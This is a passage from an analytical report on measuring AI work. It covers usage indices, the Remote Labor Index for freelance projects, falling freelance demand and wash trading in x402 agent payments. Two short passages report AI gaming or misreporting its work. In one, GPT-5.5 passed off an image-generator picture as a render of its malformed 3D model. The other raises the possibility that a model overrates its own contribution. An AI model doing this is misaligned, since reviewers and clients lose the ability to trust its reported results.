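Only Anthropic can inspect the records behind these figures. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) built an alternative from public data. They took about 1.67 million unique English conversations from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT. A language model judged 47% of them relevant to work, and the researchers matched each of those to up to three O*NET tasks.

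Their results broadly agree with Anthropic's about where people use AI, with heavy use in computing, finance and the arts and little in law. But only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first report. The researchers lowered the threshold to suit their smaller dataset, so it is hard to say how much of the tenfold difference is real. Matching errors also contribute. For example, the index shows surprisingly high use in protective services, the group that includes police and guards, because the software assigned translation requests to that group.

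Somerstep and colleagues measured capability by testing an agent built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in nine occupations. They generated almost 5,000 scenarios, each combining several O*NET tasks with software tools. In one, a human resources specialist wants to test an employee's programming skills. The agent has to find the employee in the staff system, check her leave, write a quiz, schedule it and send the specialist the link.

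The agent averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps but made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. An agent can do every step of the scheduling job in the right order and still book the exam for the wrong day. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of the workflow, but its tool calls became less accurate and it made more claims that the tools' output didn't support.

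Somerstep and colleagues conclude that capability is ahead of adoption, because the agent could complete a larger share of the scenarios than people's recorded use covered. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The WildChat conversations involve older models, some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Kimi K2.5 is from 2026, so the index compares past adoption with present capability. The capability score also counts a scenario as complete if the sequence of steps was perfect, even if the details were wrong. Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools and the user as well as acting as the agent, so the agent never had to deal with real software or a real colleague. The nine occupations had frequent AI use and plenty of matching tools, so they are a poor guide to other occupations.

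The index's main contribution is its method, which other researchers could repeat with newer conversations and agents, whereas only Anthropic can repeat an analysis of Claude's records.

### Software and AI research

Programmers rank highest in observed exposure, and companies that build AI publish unusually detailed figures about their own programming. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies may count AI-written code differently. The term could cover both a line that an engineer accepts from an autocomplete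 tool and a whole program that an agent writes on its own.

Anthropic has reported smaller gains on measures closer to useful results. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the median estimate among research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In its August risk report, the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These figures come from different months and groups of people, but the differences between them are large enough to matter.

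AI makes code easier to produce, which encourages people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't save anyone four years.

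Another Anthropic series tracks results more closely. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Unlike the automation share, this series rose steeply as new models arrived, so it may be the better signal. However, it covers only one company, and another Claude model judged the sessions.

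AI research also involves deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. To try to measure this broader work, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That is still far below Claude's share of the code, as one would expect if leading research is harder than writing code.

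The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate its own contribution, or a change in how it interprets the word "lead" might look like progress. An outside group could test for both problems by having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so whether the agents led the project depends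 on what "led" means. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### More code than finished software

Studies of developers in general show a similar gap between activity and output. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to a shared codebase, so this figure doesn't measure how much software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

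At the upper end of that range, an analyst who could see only coding activity would conclude that developers were producing 2.8 times as much as before, although they were producing only 1.3 times as many releases. Activity per release would have more than doubled.

Bottlenecks explain part of this. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time on a project, and agents make the writing eight times faster. The writing now takes 5% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the project finishes in 65% of the original time, or about 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a case at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the constraint.

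The factor by which activity exceeds output depends on how each product records its work, so an analyst can't correct for it by dividing every product's count by the same number. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million public contributions to coding agents, 77% of them to Claude Code. It counts OpenAI's Codex in pull requests, but Replit's agent in the checkpoints saved after every prompt. If Replit saved once a day instead, its agent's count would fall sharply even if the agent did the same work. A pull request may contain a week's work, while a checkpoint may contain only a changed button, so the market shares are weak evidence of which agent gets more done.

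Shares of activity depend just as much on the total used as the denominator. The Next Web reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million commits (saved sets of changes) a week on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That is 4.5% of the site's public commits, but just under 1% of the 275 million commits GitHub handles weekly.

Activity counts still have the advantage of speed. GitHub records a commit within seconds, while a release may follow months later, so a sudden rise in commits can be an early sign that people have started giving agents more work. It doesn't measure how much the agents can finish. Some of the gap Demirer and colleagues found may be due to delay, in which case releases should catch up over the following months. If they don't, much of the extra code was probably of little value, or reviewers couldn't keep up with it.

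The number of releases per commit would therefore be more informative than the number of commits. A sustained rise in that ratio would suggest that agents had begun to handle the testing, reviewing and coordinating that now hold projects back. But agents also make it easy to publish software that nobody wants, so an analyst would need to check whether people download the releases and keep using them.

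## How often do AI agents complete paid projects on their own?

The number of completed freelance projects is harder to inflate than the number of commits or releases, because each client specifies the work, agrees a price and can refuse poor results. If agents could complete such projects from brief to finished files, that would be strong evidence that they can do paid work on their own rather than only help people do it faster. Researchers have looked for this evidence by giving agents old freelance projects and by tracking demand for new ones.

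### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that people have already completed. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way and had 240 after removing unsuitable ones and adding a few from other sources.

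Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version the professional delivered. The professionals also reported how long each project took and its price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Together, the projects were worth $143,991.

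One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, plus realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Another client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover.

The agent receives the brief and the files and works without human help. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and give it one of three scores:

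1. A reasonable client would not accept the work.
2. A reasonable client would accept it, and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's version.

The completion rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. The RLI calls this the automation rate, but it is a different measure from the automation share in Anthropic's usage records, which counts delegated conversations regardless of the quality of the work.

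Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an agent's design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They therefore have three evaluators judge each attempt as a whole and take the majority vote. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. But nearly every attempt failed when the index launched, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on which attempts succeed, and this matters more now that many attempts succeed.

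### What the projects leave out

Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded projects that involve contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that was impractical to judge on their web-based platform, such as back-end development (building the parts of a program that users don't see). The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

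These exclusions probably bias the completion rate in both directions. Agents would presumably do badly at physical work and at dealing with indecisive clients. They might do well at back-end development, given how much code they already write. The completion rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for remote work as a whole.

Leaving out client contact also changes the remaining projects. Freelancers often start with a vague request, ask what the client means and revise the first draft. In the RLI, the brief already contains everything the agent needs, which makes the job easier. But the agent can't show anyone a draft, so it may fail a project because of one misreading that a short message to the client would have corrected.

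### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best completion rate rose slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Results published | System | Completion rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.17% | 10 of 240 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1%, later 15.8% | 35 of 218 at first |
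| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 of 240 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

The last column follows from the published rates. The November results come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report on the 10 November leaderboard.

Evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects for Fable 5's first result when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its completion rate would have been 14.6% (35 of 240). The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%.

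Sampling error is a bigger source of uncertainty than the missing projects. With a completion rate of *p* = 0.161 on *n* = 218 projects, the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 21%. This calculation treats the projects as a random sample of similar work and doesn't account for the exclusions or for evaluators' mistakes.

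The early differences between systems were too small to interpret. Going from 2.5% to 4.17% meant completing only four more projects, which could easily be luck. Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects (1.25%), compared with six for the leaders at launch. That gap is weak evidence for The Decoder's conclusion that progress doesn't track release dates neatly, which it based on Gemini 3 Pro scoring below much older systems. By contrast, Fable 5.2's 95% interval is about 35% to 47%, well above that of any system in July.

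The test conditions also changed. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July they had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out. This pair is a small agent network, so some of the improvement may come from the scaffold rather than the model. It is unclear whether anything else changed before November, when Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and its successor scored more than twice that.

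According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% but can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take the score above 100%.

### Which projects agents complete, and at what cost

The early successes were mostly cheap projects. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch but earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value of all the projects. The projects it completed were worth about $287 on average, less than half the mean price. Agents succeeded mainly at making sound effects, logos and advertisements, separating vocals from music, and writing reports.

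Agents did worse at following a precise brief across several files. In a ring project, an agent was supposed to edit the client's picture, but it ignored the picture and generated two new rings that didn't match each other. Of the failed attempts at launch, 45.6% were of unprofessional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with some having both faults. Architectural plans and 3D models that must agree from every angle were still among the hardest projects in November.

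How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it. METR's time horizon depends on tasks becoming harder for AI as they take people longer, but in the RLI, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with human time. Agents can finish in minutes some artwork or code that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music or test a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore hard to extend to freelance work in general.

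Failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, it would have cost about $950 per completed project, compared with a mean human price of $633. The true cost was lower, because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. But someone would also have had to inspect about six deliverables to find one worth accepting. At Fable 5.2's completion rate, the same budget would mean about $360 per completed project. Clients might therefore ignore agents for a long time while the completion rate climbs, then adopt them quickly once the cost of checking and failed attempts falls far enough.

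Mazeika and colleagues propose measuring this economic effect with "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total cost of all the projects if each one goes to the cheapest supplier that completes it, whether a person or any of the tested agents. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them, and an agent can complete only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%, although the completion rate is 33%. Autoflation is useful because it counts what a varied group of agents can do between them, but it assumes that the buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project. An agent network would have to find that out for itself.

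### Automated judges overrate newer models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it. It built a judge from a leading AI agent, which opened both versions of a project in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted a single threshold so that the judge gave four earlier systems about the same combined completion rate as the human evaluators had, 3.3%. It then ran the judge on two newer models:

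| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 more than twice too high, but it ranked the systems in nearly the right order.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. An evaluator has to operate specialised software properly and look at the work as a client would, and current agents are weak at this. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture from the model. Its model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the model and inspect its shape to catch this.

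The automated judge's bias grew as the models improved, which makes it harder to correct than a constant bias. Between the earlier systems and GPT-5.5, the completion rate roughly doubled in the human evaluations but rose about sixfold in the automated ones. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as submitting an empty folder, and more mistakes that only a careful inspection would find.

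The same problem could affect the success rates in Anthropic's usage records, which are Claude's own estimates. If newer models produce failed work that looks more convincing, part of any rise in those rates may not reflect real improvement.

### Why GDPval gives a different picture

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI work with that of professionals, but it uses single deliverables instead of whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues describe AI models as near human parity on its tasks, which include writing, web search and administration. At the time, the best agent on their own index, the RLI, completed 2.5% of the projects. Someone who saw only the GDPval results would therefore have thought agents were much closer to replacing professionals than someone who saw only the RLI results.

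The type of work explains much of the gap. Language models have always been strongest at text, but the RLI includes a lot of design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Projects with more parts are also more likely to fail. An agent with an independent 85% chance of getting each part right would complete a ten-part project only about 20% of the time.

The same arithmetic can produce a sudden jump in the project success rate. If the agent's success rate on each part rises from 85% to 95%, its success rate on the whole project rises from 20% to 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors aren't independent. But a jump like the one between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 doesn't require an equally large improvement in the underlying skills. Tracking success rates on parts of projects as well as whole ones could therefore give earlier warning of such jumps.

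More recent GDPval results are harder to compare with the RLI. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Fable 5 an Elo score of 1932 on its own version, GDPval-AA. Elo scores rank models by how often they beat each other. Fable 5 scored clearly higher than Opus 4.8, the previous leader, as it did on the RLI a month later. But an Elo score of this kind doesn't measure how often a client would accept the work, and a model could rank first even if every model's work was unusable.

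The RLI and GDPval are tests, although their tasks come from paid work. No client pays the agent, and the agent doesn't have to find the job, negotiate a price or answer for mistakes. The testers also choose the tasks and the scaffold. Showing what agents do in the economy requires evidence from the market.

### What has happened to freelance demand

Demand has fallen for small freelance jobs, the obvious place to look for agents replacing people. In early 2026, Upwork's management told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Huxiu also cites Vollna, a data company that analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing and 20% in translation.

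*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (June 2026), a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, covers 49,610 freelancers who completed about 2.26 million Upwork contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

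The timing of these declines makes it doubtful that agents now complete the missing projects. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an earlier study of 1.4 million freelance listings, which found that postings for work prone to automation had fallen by 21% relative to manual work by July 2023. ChatGPT was then mainly a chat product, and hardly anyone had an agent that could complete a project alone. In early 2026, when Upwork's management spoke of losing small contracts, the best completion rate on the RLI was still at most about 4%, even though half of the RLI's projects cost $200 or less.

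Many of the lost postings more likely disappeared because clients now do the work themselves with AI. A shop owner who once paid $80 for product descriptions may now spend an hour writing them with ChatGPT. The posting disappears, but a person still guided the work, corrected it and decided when it was good enough. She may also accept a worse result because it is almost free, whereas the RLI requires work as good as a professional's.

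Freelancers also use AI, which can change prices without replacing them. Siddiq and Zhang found that in the exposed categories, education, job history, client ratings and other signs of skill became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired. The posted hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers. This makes sense if AI helps weaker freelancers produce work closer to that of stronger ones. These findings are evidence of what people can do with AI, since a client who could leave the whole project to an agent wouldn't need a freelancer.

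Upwork (2026) reports that contract starts in generative AI and creative production rose by 90% over a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings would therefore have grown by about 65%, so earnings per contract alone would be a misleading measure of demand.

The Polish platform Useme had the opposite pattern. In the year to September 2026, the number of copywriting contracts fell by 12% but their median value rose by more than 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*. If the mean rose as much as the median, clients spent about 7% more on copywriting. They may have stopped buying the smallest jobs, or combined several jobs into one contract.

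Changes in job size also make it harder to interpret the study that OpenAI and Upwork published on 10 November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related fixed-price postings had budgets about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same subcategory and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts that involved AI recorded about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

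The simplest interpretation is that AI-related jobs are larger but pay about the same per hour. However, the budget and hours figures come from different contracts, and the study doesn't establish that AI caused the differences. Clients may mention AI more often when they plan an ambitious project. Either way, humans worked the extra hours, so these contracts involve a good deal of work that clients didn't leave to agents alone.

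Clients may also post fewer jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a weak economy or a move to another platform. Huxiu reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, while the overall market fell by 19.1%. Entry-level postings therefore fell by about 13% relative to the market. AI may have caused part of the overall decline too, but a count of postings can't separate its effect from other causes.

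Poor AI work can create new job postings. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites an article in *The Guardian* for the finding that listings for cleaning up AI-generated work rose by 87%. If a client has an agent build a website and then hires a freelancer to repair it, the number of postings may not change. A better agent would make the repair unnecessary, so postings would fall because agents had improved. The total would be more informative if platforms counted repair jobs separately.

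### What a record of real completions would contain

Measuring completion in the economy would require recording what each client asked for, how much people helped, whether the client accepted the result, and how much rework it needed later. The record would have to count choosing the agent, correcting it midway and checking the final files as human help. Otherwise, a project that an employee supervised for three hours would look the same as one that needed no supervision.

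The completion rate can vary widely depending on how completion is defined. Suppose a company gives agents 100 projects and accepts 40 of the results. Employees had to step in on 25 of those 40, and five of the other 15 need repairs within a month. The completion rate is 40% if acceptance is enough, 15% if the agents also had to work alone, and 10% if the work also had to go a month without repairs.

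Platforms such as Upwork hold briefs, contracts, payments and client ratings, which show a lot about what clients wanted and whether they accepted the work. These records show less about how the work was done, since a freelancer may use an agent for everything and not mention it. This could change as agents use the platforms directly. Upwork now has a Model Context Protocol server that lets customers hire, win jobs and manage work from inside their AI tools. The server's logs could show some of what agents do, though a logged action may come from an agent acting on its own or from a person clicking a button.

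AI companies have the transcripts, which show much of the human help but rarely whether the client accepted the result. Clients know about later repairs, but that information is scattered across thousands of firms that seldom have a reason to collect it. OpenAI and Upwork have already compared what people ask ChatGPT to do with what they hire freelancers for. With clients' permission, the two companies could follow a sample of projects from the first prompt to the final payment, then ask the clients three months later what they had to fix.

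## What do payments between AI agents show?

Upwork's records show what people pay other people to do. If AI agents bought skills from each other, their payments could show what agents pay other agents to do. Suppose an agent that can't read Japanese pays another agent two cents to translate a supplier's price list. The buyer can now finish a job it couldn't have done alone, and the payment leaves a record of the exchange. Tomašev and colleagues imagine networks in which agents buy the skills they lack from each other without an orchestrator. A growing network of such payments might therefore be a sign of growing collective capability.

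Many of these payments are also recorded on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read these ledgers, whereas AI companies decide what to publish from their usage records. New payments appear within seconds, but it is hard to work out who paid whom and why.

### How an x402 payment works

The most widely used system for these payments is x402, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after an unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required", which Visa says web engineers reserved in 1997 for a time when people would routinely pay for content online. That never happened, partly because a fixed card fee of, say, 30 cents made a one-cent purchase uneconomic.

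Payments through x402 use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. Nearly all of them use USDC, a stablecoin from the company Circle. Suppose an agent wants the text of a web page from Firecrawl, a service that charges $0.01 per query. The payment then goes through five steps, which Cloudflare's *x402* describes in more technical terms:

1. The agent's software requests the text from the server.
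2. The server responds with "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The software signs a transfer of one cent from its wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain on the server's behalf, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
5. The server returns the text.

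The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare. In Coinbase's version, the facilitator checks the signature, the server does the work, and then the facilitator submits the transfer.

Most published figures count settlements, which are completed transfers. The blockchain records the payer's and recipient's addresses, the amount and the time, but not what the payer asked for or received. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of systems for commerce between agents, that x402 authorises a payment without establishing that the work met the buyer's requirements. A settlement is therefore much weaker evidence of capability than a completed project on the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators inspect the result.

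### Why settlements are cheap to manufacture

Adding a transaction to a blockchain costs a fee, called gas, which normally discourages people from filling the ledger with pointless transfers. In x402, the facilitator pays this fee rather than the payer. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the gas for 136.7 million settlements came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $142,996.

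Someone with two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth a million times and still have it. Paying oneself to make activity look larger is called wash trading. Services have an incentive to do it because the public index x402scan ranks them by their number of completed payments. Promoters of several crypto tokens also have an incentive, because they use settlement counts to promote them.

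Even a tiny fee seems to reduce the number of settlements. Coinbase's facilitator, which handled 63.5% of the settlements in the study, introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, and daily settlements began their largest sustained fall that day. Some large operators were also winding down in January, so the fee may not explain the whole fall. Coinbase charges $0.001 per transaction after the first 1,000 each month, so a million fake payments still cost only about $1,000.

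Nothing on the blockchain shows who or what controls the payer, so an agent that has decided to buy something, a script that runs every minute and a person clicking a button all leave the same record. Investigators of wash trading on crypto exchanges look for machine-like behaviour, such as identical amounts, regular timing and many wallets with the same source of funds. These clues are much less useful for x402, because real agents work around the clock, pay a fixed price per request and often get their money from one company account. Ling and colleagues therefore rely mainly on whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control.

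### Tracing 136.7 million settlements

The July 2026 study covers every x402 settlement the researchers could identify on Base, the blockchain with the most x402 activity, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Transactions carry no x402 label, so the researchers counted a USDC transfer as a settlement if it used the type of signed authorisation that x402 requires and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it.

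With both conditions, the total is $44.1 million over 136,708,672 settlements, an average of 32 cents. Either condition alone would have greatly inflated the total. Counting all transfers that use this type of authorisation gives $772 million, because other services use it too. Counting every USDC transfer from the addresses that submit such authorisations gives $42.3 billion, because those addresses also handle unrelated trading.

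Ling and colleagues identified each payer from the signature on the transfer, which gave them 491,587 paying wallets. The blockchain lists the facilitator as the sender of each transaction, so counting senders would have attributed every purchase to 129 facilitator addresses.

One operator can own thousands of wallets, so the researchers also grouped wallets that probably belonged together. They linked wallets that had received their money from the same specialised source, or whose addresses shared an ending too unusual to be a coincidence. They didn't link wallets through exchanges, because exchanges fund huge numbers of unrelated people. With wallets grouped this way, just three operators account for more than half of all the payments, whereas it takes 112 individual wallets to do so.

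The researchers then drew a payment graph, with addresses as points and transfers as arrows between them. It included the x402 payments, the transfers that had funded the payers, and the transfers recipients made to pass on the money they received. This let them trace money that returned to its source. If a funder gives dollars to 300 wallets, the wallets pay one seller, and the seller returns the dollars to the funder, nobody has bought anything from an outsider.

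They sorted the settlements into three classes:

| Class | What the record shows | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient belongs to no group linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% |

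Three wallets produced more than 90% of the fictitious settlements. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets either $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's main address, worth $415,765 in total, which was possible only because the same money circulated many times. The main address sent 98.34% of what it received back to the funder, so these payments, almost a quarter of all x402 settlements on Base, cost the operator a net $6,917.

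The unattributed settlements are not necessarily genuine. Ling and colleagues had seven people label a sample of payers, then trained statistical models on 438 of those labels. The models flagged about 88% of the remaining 457,400 payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because the labellers may have mistaken honest automation for fake activity.

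By the researchers' estimate, at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was real trade. That upper limit includes everything they could not prove fictitious. Their lower figure, $187,861, counts only what unlinked payers sent to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue. Real trade could be lower still, since a seller could own a paying wallet without leaving any link that the method detects.

They conclude that the settlement count measures how easily someone can produce settlements, rather than measuring adoption. The evidence for this is strong, because even if every group classified as internal on a single type of evidence were independent trade, fictitious and internal settlements would still make up 72% of the total, down from 85%.

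However, internal payments can be genuine, which matters more for judging collective capability than adoption. A company might run a capable network of agents that pay each other from the company's wallets. A platform that holds wallets for its customers' agents could also look like one linked group. The study would classify such payments as internal, which is correct for its purpose, even if the agents were doing impressive work together. Distinguishing such a network from a wash-trading scheme requires looking at how the payments connect.

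### Stars instead of a marketplace

On Base, the payments form stars, in which many wallets pay one central address and almost nobody else. The 20 largest stars contain 93% of all settlements. Within x402, recipients rarely send money back to the wallets that paid them, and there are hardly any chains in which one address pays a second and the second pays a third. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair has no payers in common.

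Agents with complementary skills would probably leave a different pattern of payments. In the financial report example from Tomašev and colleagues, the orchestrator would pay the search agent, the document agent and the agent that runs code, so the three sellers would share a buyer. If the document agent hired a translator, there would also be a chain. Both patterns were nearly absent, which is decent evidence that no large network of specialists was trading through x402 on Base in this period. Ordinary billing also looks like a star, since thousands of households pay one electricity company and never pay each other, so the absence isn't evidence of fraud.

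By number of payments, the best candidate in these data for the "intelligence core" that Tomašev and colleagues describe would be lnpay, whose wallets mostly moved the same money in circles. A monitor triggered by transaction frequency would have flagged three wallets paying themselves. The most densely connected part of the graph had only 94 addresses and included none of the busiest recipients.

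Between October and December 2025, the number of active wallets fell from 175,234 to 46,791, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. Ling and colleagues associate the six largest movements in the payment series with the launch of a speculative token, operators turning their campaigns on and off, and Coinbase's new fee, none of which involves an improvement in AI. A new version of x402 in December had no visible effect.

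Wallets that paid advertised services also had a clear daily rhythm, while those in the fictitious and internal classes paid at almost the same rate day and night. On a scale where 0 means no daily rhythm, the median scores were 0.79 for customers of advertised services, 0.12 for internal payers and 0.08 for fictitious ones. This suggests that the real customers are mostly people, or agents acting at people's request. But a network of agents that worked without people would also pay day and night, so as agents become more independent, a test based on timing will become more likely to misclassify them as scripts.

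### How much comes from agents?

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) tries to estimate the share of payments that agents make, using data from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. TRM identified $52.7 million in x402 payments on the blockchains Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million.

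He then applied two tests. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also requires that the pattern lasted months, and that the payer either bought from more than one seller or appeared in a public registry of agents. Of the $25.62 million, 0.6% (roughly $150,000) passed the strict test and 7.5% (roughly $1.9 million) passed the permissive one, over about 16 months.

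Both tests assume that an agent explores, whereas a script pays the same price repeatedly. An agent that bought the same two-cent translation every morning would fail both tests, and a script that varied its payments at random could pass the permissive one. Hodge accepts that the method may miss agents with a single purpose. This is a serious gap for studying patchwork AGI, since specialised agents might well buy the same thing repeatedly. Removing sellers with fewer than ten buyers could also remove a network of specialists in its first weeks.

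The recipient may not be an agent either. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, finds that buyers mostly pay for developer tools such as web scraping, browser sessions and image generation. Sales teams' agents also pay a few cents per request for contact details from a service that combines several databases. These purchases extend what an agent can do, but they are closer to buying a tool than to delegating work to another agent, since the seller is often an ordinary software service that people also pay for by card.

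The mix of purchases has also changed a lot. According to Hodge, much of the identifiable trade on Base in late 2025 was consistent with speculation in new tokens. In the first half of 2026, most of it went to a single payment contract, and AI services became prominent again in the middle of the year. A rise in the total could therefore come from a trend in crypto trading.

### Why the published totals disagree

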